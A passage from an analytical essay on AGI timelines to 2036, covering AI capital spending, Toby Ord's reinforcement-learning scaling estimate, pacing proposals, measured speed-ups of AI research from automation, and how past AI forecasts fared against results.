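Money may well be the tightest limit. Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The four spent about $410 billion in 2025, so their total could rise by 80% in a year. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that Alphabet and Meta are now spending more cash than they take in.

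Anthropic's accounts show both why investors keep funding it and why they might stop. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, twelve times the figure a year earlier. But quarter-on-quarter growth fell from about 144% to 47%, and an operating profit turned into an operating loss of $567 million. The net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge. Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion in future years, thirteen times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. It can keep those promises only if revenue keeps growing quickly. Growth of 47% a quarter, if sustained, would still more than quadruple revenue in a year.

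Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* projects that once the leading companies have most of the world's chips, quadrupling their computing power every year would require global spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double each year, even as computing gets cheaper. Even if spending only doubled each year, it would rise from about $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030, around 7% of current annual world output. Epoch AI concludes that growth at this rate is "not sustainable" unless AI transforms the economy first.

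That is a forecast of slower growth, not a halt. If the total computing power of the world's AI chips triples in a year, two thirds of it is new. Suppose spending on chips then stays flat, each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year, and nobody retires old chips. The total would still grow about ninefold in five years, an average of 55% a year. If it kept tripling every year, it would grow 243-fold.

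Others put the turning point at about the same time. A forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, forecasts that the computing power used for training will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Todd argued in *The case for AGI by 2030* that the world will probably either have general AI by around 2030 or see progress slow significantly.

The yearly chance of general AI should then fall too. Suppose it is 10% while computing power quadruples each year, and drops in proportion to about 3% once growth slows to 50% a year. If growth slows at the end of 2030, the chance of general AI is 34% by then and 45% by the end of 2036. With no slowdown, it would be 65% by the end of 2036. If general AI has not arrived by the start of 2031, the slowdown scenario gives it only a 17% chance of arriving in the next six years.

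The drop might be gentler than this, because researchers would still be learning how to use the large stock of chips built before 2030. It might not happen at all if AI itself improved the software fast enough. But if present methods have not produced general AI by around 2030, a slowdown then would give sceptics much of their case against its arrival by 2036, even if progress continued.

### Ord's million data centres

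Toby Ord thinks the growth of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is already close to its limit. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), he estimated what it would take to repeat its past scale-up.

The calculation starts from charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Letting the model use 100 times as much computing power to answer raised its score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised the score about half as much, from 33% to 66%, so matching the first gain would take about 10,000 times as much.

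Ord then compares both with ordinary training on text. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more computing power, and two earlier studies found that matching such a step with longer answers takes about 1,000 times more. Doubling the number of tenfold increases, from three to six, gives a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning for one more step of that size.

Ord estimates that companies had already increased the computing power used for reinforcement learning a millionfold. This at most doubled the cost of training, because they started from almost nothing. Another millionfold increase would multiply nearly the whole cost. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips in its Colossus data centre and used about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for training on text. Using a million times as much for reinforcement learning would require replacing every chip with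 five new data centres the size of Colossus, and running them would take five years of the world's electricity.

The electricity figure holds up. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, give Colossus a power draw of 300 megawatts and a hardware cost of $7 billion. A million copies of Colossus would need about 85 times the world's average electricity generation. Five years of the world's supply would run them for three weeks, and a three-month run would take about 21 years' supply. The hardware would cost $7 quadrillion, more than sixty times annual world output.

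Bouchard cites this result as one of the main reasons for almost ruling out AGI by 2032, and adds that users might not notice the improvement. That misreads Ord, because the million data centres he describes would produce an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which almost everyone noticed.

The calculation also assumes that companies will keep using 2025 methods and chips, and that one company's results on contest mathematics apply generally. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) reports that Epoch AI finds the data too limited, partly because OpenAI had removed the numbers from a chart's horizontal axis. Ord's later version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, includes a labelled chart that confirms his reading of the axis, but the evidence still comes from only a few models.

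The stronger reply is that more efficient methods could replace much of the millionfold increase in raw computing power. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms make a given amount of computing power worth about 3.5 times more each year. If that rate held for reinforcement learning, and companies also quadrupled their computing power each year, the effective amount would grow 14-fold a year and reach a millionfold in a little over five years. Applying the rate this way is a guess, because the estimate doesn't come from reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning does benefit when models need less computing power to run, because most of its computing goes into attempting problems. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

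Progress since October 2025 also counts against the more pessimistic readings. METR's horizon rose from about two hours with GPT-5 to a working week in fifteen months. Ord had written that training on text had stalled, but Wiblin attributes Claude Mythos's jump in ability in the spring to a new round of such training. Ord also expected further gains to come mainly from longer and therefore more expensive answers. But a Redwood Research analysis cited by Wiblin found that AI still completes tasks at the edge of its ability for about 3% of what a person would cost, even as the tasks have grown longer. The later version of Ord's argument allowed for another 10-fold or 100-fold increase in cheap reinforcement learning, so a good year in 2026 does not refute it. His argument is a sound case against repeating one method unchanged, but it gives little reason to rule out general AI by 2036.

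### Choosing to wait, or having to

Public opposition could also prevent general AI from being built. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Such votes can make sites scarcer and more expensive, but a company that loses one can build in another town or country. They would threaten the 2036 date only if state or national governments also restricted data centres.

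In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The signatories want the means to slow down because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not call for an immediate slowdown.

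Anthropic has since tried a small slowdown on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Pausing Anthropic's largest training run for six weeks delays progress by far less than six weeks because its researchers continue smaller-scale work and all its competitors keep working.

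Amodei also wants a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Even if such a model appeared every year and all other work stopped during each wait, 90-day waits would total only two and a half years by the end of 2036. A long international halt would delay progress far more, but no government has agreed to one.

Whether governments halt AI development is a separate question from whether companies know how to build general AI. If a treaty stopped companies in 2031, a forecast of "not by 2036" would be correct even if they could otherwise have built it by then. Some of the main forecasts, including those from Grace and colleagues' survey and the AI Futures Project, don't account for such a halt, so readers have to lower them to get the overall chance of general AI by 2036. For example, if the chance without intervention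 is 45%, and governments would block general AI until after 2036 in one in five of the cases where companies would otherwise have built it by then, the overall chance is 36%.

The size of that correction is hard to guess, because governments are most likely to step in when general AI looks close. A halt would also be easier to reverse than a missing idea would be to find. Unless the halt also covered chip factories, companies would have more computing power when it ended than when it began.

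## Whether AI will speed up its own development

The companies may not have to find the missing ideas themselves if they can build an AI that finds them. In the 1960s, the British mathematician I. J. Good described how a machine better than people at designing machines could design a better successor, which could then design a better one still. He called the result an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo's forecast for 2027 depends on something like it, and Patel now expects automated research to supply what present models lack. Erdil gives an explosion only a 10% to 20% chance before 2029.

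AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments for the next model, which is a weak version of this loop. The dispute is about how strong the loop can become, and whether it can produce new ideas or only speed up work on existing ones.

### What would weaken the loop

People would still have to do some of the work. If AI does a share *f* of the work *k* times faster, the whole goes

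1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

times faster. Here *f* counts the time that each part used to take people. The first term is the time people still need, and the second is the time AI needs.

| Share of the work AI does | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
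| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

If people still do half of the work, research can at most double in speed, however good the AI is at the other half. Benson-Tilsen guesses that AI would speed up the relevant research by not much more than a factor of two, which implies that people will still have to do about half of it.

The formula also shows why AI can write most of a company's code without speeding up its research much. Suppose coding takes 30% of a researcher's time and AI does 80% of it ten times faster. Then *f* is 0.24, and the research goes only 1.28 times faster. This estimate is a little low, since researchers can change how they work. If code takes almost no time to write, they can try twenty versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to try.

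Trying twenty versions takes chips, however, and a thousand AI researchers would have to share the same chips as the people they replaced. Chips already appear to be scarce. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power that Astra-class models used for reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), so researchers apparently had plenty of other experiments waiting.

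Ideas may also get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of its efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If the first doubling takes a year and each one needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and the first five take about three years in total. If each needs three times as much research as the last, the second takes eighteen months and the first five take about thirteen years. Progress speeds up only if the difficulty grows more slowly than the supply of researchers, and nobody has measured either well enough to say which grows faster.

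### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were running 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

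OpenAI published newer figures in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded 79% of the time when watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models for users.

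The hours are estimates of how long a person would need. For the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases with unclear outcomes. It updated the method for the November comparison. It also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the doubling doesn't measure the agents' ability alone. The agents have improved by more than the figures indicate if researchers now delegate harder work, and by less if researchers have learned which tasks to keep for themselves.

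The 46% figure covers only tasks that somebody chose to delegate, so using it as *f* in the formula would be a mistake. High-level planning still made up a minimal part of the agents' output in August. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up more and more of its researchers' time, as the formula predicts.

In answer to a hypothetical question, OpenAI's median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the agents. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The answer about computing power implies a factor of about 1.4. Few researchers have had to make such a trade, so these estimates of the overall gain are rough, but they are far below what some measures of output suggest.

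Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, contains several of those measures. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

Its experiments are more informative. In one, Claude is given a program that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. This kind of work is a real part of AI research, but it is ideal for AI because the goal is fixed and success is measured by running time.

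In another experiment, agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. A method's score was the share of a performance gap it closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

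Choosing what to do next is the ability most in doubt. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best of April 2026. If one Claude is a fair judge of another, this suggests that Claude's judgement is improving. It does not show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, since Anthropic picked moments when they had gone wrong.

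Like Demski, Anthropic expects small improvements to contribute a lot. It argues that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart. In between, it says, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, and AI is already good at this work. Doing this work faster would help much less if general AI needs another idea as important as the transformer.

### How much faster research really goes

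In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic found large gains plausible but expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

There are good reasons to discount such answers. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. Newer tools seem to save time. The AI Futures Project cites a later METR study in which programmers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR considered this an underestimate because people who expected a lot from AI were less willing to take part. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

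People can also overestimate the value of their extra output, even when they measure the amount correctly. A researcher might now make fifty charts a week instead of five, but the extra forty-five are ones she previously thought weren't worth the trouble. METR therefore separates the gain on old tasks, the gain on new tasks and the gain in value. In its survey of 349 technical workers, the median reported gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, and METR was sceptical even of that.

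Randomized experiments can measure how much AI speeds up research without relying on anyone's impressions. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or the later Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a large gain between two models released in the same year, but it comes from a small pilot with a single, automatically scored task.

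None of these studies measures whether AI is improving faster, which matters most for the loop. METR tried to measure this in the assessment of Anthropic that led the AI Futures Project to bring its dates forward. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025.

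*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the published basis for the estimate, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it.

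Anthropic said in an August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report. Outside experts had expected less. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In the same article, Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's automation data and projects that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027.

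A twofold speedup is the best single estimate available, though outsiders can't check the redacted evidence behind it. In the formula, if AI works ten times as fast as people, a twofold speedup means AI does about 56% of the work. A fourfold speedup would require 83%, so AI would have to take over well over half of the work people still do, which is probably the hardest to automate. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

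### Papers that claim self-improvement

Researchers outside the leading companies have also built systems that improve themselves, usually by rewriting their own instructions, tools or training data. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving, and asked whether each showed only that the final system was better or also that it had become better at improving itself. An intelligence explosion requires the second, but a fixed procedure can improve a product repeatedly without getting any better at improving it.

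Chen and colleagues recommend a swap test, in which researchers give the earlier and later versions of the procedure that makes the improvements the same starting system and the same budget, then compare what they produce. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better procedure, only 4 made this comparison. Only 60% of the 90 studies tested the final system on tasks that hadn't been used to choose the changes, and only 22% evaluated two or more complete runs, so many of the successes could be due to luck.

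In one robotics study in the audit, changes to the robot's skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never managed the task it was meant to learn. If the test is faulty, a self-improvement loop can appear to make steady progress while making none. These papers provide little evidence that self-improvement works, though they don't show that it fails. Anthropic's test of how well models speed up a program is useful because each new model starts with the same code, but it measures skill at only one small part of AI development.

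### What researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to progress from helping programmers to handling parts of a research project, and then to running whole projects. They disagreed about what would happen after that and when. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at the companies.

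The sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously, because Field and colleagues found some of the 182 researchers they invited by searching for papers with terms such as "intelligence explosion". The interviews are better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view.

Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research in-house, and only a fifth expected a public release. Interviewees thought that a company would not want to help its rivals, and that it might earn more by using its chips for research than for serving customers. If companies do withhold these models, outsiders could be late to notice an acceleration. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's speed-up is clear only when the data include unreleased models.

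In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how well the best model would do on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, as a sign of whether AI could soon improve itself. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. Even so, the median expert had expected that score to take five years.

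In a small 2025 pilot study, METR and the institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. They defined this as effective compute growing by as large a factor in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. The experts generally assumed that such an acceleration would mean general AI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split.

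### A month of open-ended research

METR and the institute also asked the superforecasters and experts how their forecasts would change if AI reached various milestones by 2027. A high score on day-long research tasks would change both groups' forecasts little, because many of them already expected it. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters would raise their estimate from 8% to 18% and the experts would raise theirs from 20% to 20.5%, which would remove most of the disagreement between the groups.

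These medians are fragile because there were so few participants, but the milestone is a good one. A long task with a clear specification would be weaker evidence, since AI can already do some programming that takes people weeks. In a fair test, AI agents and strong human researchers would each get a month, the same computing budget and the same broad goal, such as making a model learn from fewer examples. They would have to choose their own research questions. Judges would then apply each side's best idea to a larger training run that neither side had seen, to check whether it works only on small models.

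If Kokotajlo is right, AI should win such contests regularly before the end of 2028. Benson-Tilsen's view implies that AI will keep winning contests that can be scored quickly and lose those where someone first has to work out what to measure. Repeated AI wins would make it hard to keep assuming that the missing ideas will arrive at the pace of human research. If people were still clearly ahead at the end of 2028, an explosion before 2030 would look unlikely, and general AI by 2036 would depend much more on what human researchers discover.

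## How well past forecasts of AI have done

The founders of AI predicted much faster progress than occurred, and their record is the sceptics' main historical evidence. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no machine beat the champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky predicted that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

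Some early forecasts were cautious. Donald Michie polled 67 British and American researchers in 1972, and almost all thought human-level AI was at least 20 years away. The most common answer was more than 50 years. Later predictions still inspire little confidence. The RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a study of 95 of them, in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala could not tell experts' forecasts from those of non-experts, or from earlier forecasts that had already failed.

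Simon's and Minsky's failed predictions are a good reason to distrust anyone who names a year with confidence. They are weaker evidence that today's forecasts are too early, because Simon and Minsky had almost no measurements of progress to go on. Forecasters now have plenty, and in the past few years most of them have underestimated how fast AI would improve.

### The panel's forecasts and the results

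In October 2026 Todd compared a year and a half of forecasts, including his own as a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, with what happened. The table shows the panel's median forecasts alongside the results.

| Forecast | Median | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 | 19 and 44 points too low, with four years left |
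| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard problems), end of 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% around the end of 2025 | At least 19 points too low |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 | Roughly reached, with seven months left |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $105 billion by August 2026 | At least 14% too low |

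The forecasts were furthest off on FrontierMath. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by 2030. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he forecast 32% for the end of 2026, and models had reached 40% by the end of 2025. He blames part of his error on treating every percentage point as equal. When scores are low, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a straight line through the early results falls far short of the later ones.

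Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, so the September models were given a somewhat different test from the one the panel had in mind. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. But leaked answers can't explain the 2026 proofs of open problems, because those problems had no known solutions.

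The sources disagree about the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro. Todd gives 53% at the end of 2025, while the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* gives 33%, or five problems out of 15. With so few problems, a model that solves five could have a true success rate from about 15% to 58%, so chance alone could explain the gap. The median expert's forecast was below both figures.

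Todd is slightly unfair to the panel about the time horizon. He writes that most people expected three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI got there in April, but three hours was the public's median. Experts and superforecasters expected a little more, and according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes that METR published in May was just short of their figures. They still underestimated the pace, since the best published figure when the survey opened in April was only an hour and a half. The model behind the May figure had a 50% horizon at least five times as long as its 80% horizon. If the same ratio holds for GPT-6 Astra, whose 50% horizon is about a working week, its 80% horizon is up to eight hours. The median expert did not expect that until 2030, and the median superforecaster not until 2028. This comparison is rough because METR has changed its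 tasks since May.

Revenue matters more than any test score, because customers pay only for work they find useful. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put the combined revenue rate at $30 billion at the start of the year and $105 billion in August. They caution that Anthropic books the full price of sales through cloud platforms while OpenAI books only its share, which makes Anthropic look larger. Anthropic seems to have expected slower growth. Epoch AI cites reports that it projected growth of fourfold or less for 2026, but its revenue rate had risen about sevenfold by the end of July. The projection may have been deliberately low, however, since a company has good reason to give its investors a figure it can beat.

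Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in an older tournament. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7% to four AI results that later occurred, and AI experts had given them 24.6%. For one of these, an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. The same advances in language models produced all four results, so they should not be counted as separate surprises. The forecasters did not underestimate technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture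 at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

### A proof expected in 2054

The biggest error was in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, where the median forecast for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof 21 months after the survey.

The expert panel's forecasts were better, but still not good. In August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), panel members with low estimates often argued that such problems need deep conceptual breakthroughs, which they thought language models could not supply, and some thought entirely new kinds of system would be needed. They also pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one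 of the seven problems in 25 years.

Some of the low numbers reflected the prize rules rather than doubts about AI. At least two years must pass between the publication of a solution and the award, so a panel member who took the question to require an award could have expected a proof in 2026 and still given a low chance for 2027. The rules don't explain the 20% chance given for 2030, because that date left enough time for both a proof and the award.

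Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw the progress. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

This mistake is more relevant to general AI than a wrong guess about a test score, because many doubters had named an ability they thought present methods could not produce. Within about a year, those methods produced the result that was supposed to require it. The mistake is less relevant to learning on the job, where AI has had no comparable success.

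### How the optimists did

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming in early 2027 and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress, where they could measure it, had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July, with more data, they raised this to about 75%, and the AI Futures Project's August review put it at 70% to 90%.

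At 65% of the scenario's pace, 12 months of its predicted progress takes about 18 months. The scenario has superintelligence arriving about 33 months after publication. That date moves to mid-2029 at 65% of the pace and to the end of 2028 at 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo's first estimate, which also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, was mid-2030. But events in 2025 and 2026 cannot test the scenario's most disputed step, the jump from automated programming to superintelligence within a year.

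The results behind the single percentage were very uneven. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. By contrast, OpenAI's revenue rate was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, above the forecast of $18 billion. The scenario also predicted that its largest company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

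The grade also depends on how it is calculated. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% or 84% in February. The time horizon was slightly ahead of what the forecasters meant to predict, but at only 66% of the pace on their published graph, because the graph contained an error. The forecasters graded their own work, but they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet.

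The dates forecast by Kokotajlo and his colleagues have also moved back and forth. Late in 2025, Kokotajlo moved his from about 2027 to about 2030, and in April 2026 he and his colleagues shifted towards earlier dates again. Forecasters who change their minds when evidence arrives are more trustworthy than those who don't, but shifts this large within months show that any single predicted year deserves little weight.

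Company leaders' forecasts have been more clearly wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one hit and four misses among the five forecasts it had settled by September. Three of the misses were by company leaders. Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman expected agents to join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code. The fourth was by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. The number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023.

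The one-in-five success rate is unfair because this small, anonymous site picks the loudest predictions and grades them as simply right or wrong. The only one it marks right is Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet about whether AI would win an Olympiad gold medal. Yudkowsky put the chance at only a little over 16% and Paul Christiano put it at 8%, so both thought it would probably not happen. Some of the predictions marked wrong were just too early. For example, Claude now writes most of Anthropic's new code, though this is weak evidence about other companies.

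Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders expected within six months took six to eighteen months. In February 2026, Amodei's hunch was one to three years. Multiplying that by one to three gives a range from early 2027 to early 2035, all before the end of 2036. But the rule is based on predictions about the next few months, and nobody knows whether it holds for longer ones.

No one can score a slogan like "AGI 2027" unless its author states what would count as AGI and who decides. The organisers of the 2022 tournament dealt with this by asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. The expert panel similarly relies on a vote of its own members.

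### From test scores to general AI

If experts expected AI to do well on tests later than it did, they may be expecting general AI too late as well. One could correct their dates by the size of past errors, but the result depends on which past question general AI most resembles. In 2025 they expected FrontierMath scores to take about five years to reach 75%, and they took about one. Dividing the panel's 24-year wait for general AI by the same factor of five moves its date from 2050 to 2031. The researchers who said 2054 were wrong by a factor of about 17, and dividing the wait by 17 gives late 2027. But most forecasters were right that AI would not have large effects on employment and growth by now, and a correction based on those forecasts would leave the date at 2050.

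Tests are a poor guide because they consist mostly of tasks with checkable answers, which AI learns best under current training methods, and because companies compete to do well on them. A forecaster could therefore greatly underestimate how fast AI will improve on FrontierMath and still be about right on how long it will take AI to manage a school. The RAND review also warns that models may have seen the test questions before. In one study, GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, 57% of the time.

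So far, how accurately people forecast near-term AI progress has had little to do with when they expect general AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people who answered a survey at the start of that year, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. As a group, they were close on most tests. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 did slightly worse than those who expected it later, though the difference could be due to chance. Ege Erdil is an example of how someone can expect fast progress on tests but not general AI soon. He had longer timelines because he doubted that tests measure progress towards general AI, not because he expected low scores.

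The correct forecasts about jobs and growth deserve only modest credit, since it is usually safe to predict little change by next year. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that assumed no change. The panel's longer-term forecasts are riskier. The median expert expects white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% on the earlier trend, and a quarter of the experts expect it to shrink by more than 4%. However, employment is weak evidence of when general AI will exist, because adoption can lag behind the technology.

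Forecasts of how widely people use AI have erred in both directions. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* compares the AI plans American businesses reported to the Census Bureau with what they later did. Starting in 2023, adoption was slower than the businesses had expected, then briefly faster, and recently about as expected. Todd reports that most forecasters expected 4% of work to be done with AI's help at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

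Revenue is the best evidence that forecasters have underestimated more than AI's test scores, because companies can't inflate it by training their models on the answers. Even the 421 enthusiasts expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined revenue rate of only $16 billion at the end of 2025, and the result was $30.4 billion. You and Bye offer two possible explanations for the surge since then. Coding agents may have caused a one-off jump that will soon level off, or each new level of ability may keep opening up new markets. Only the second explanation would suggest that AI is getting close to doing every kind of office work.

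Taken together, these results justify moving the panel's dates earlier, but not by a factor of five or seventeen.

### Why nobody has a track record on general AI

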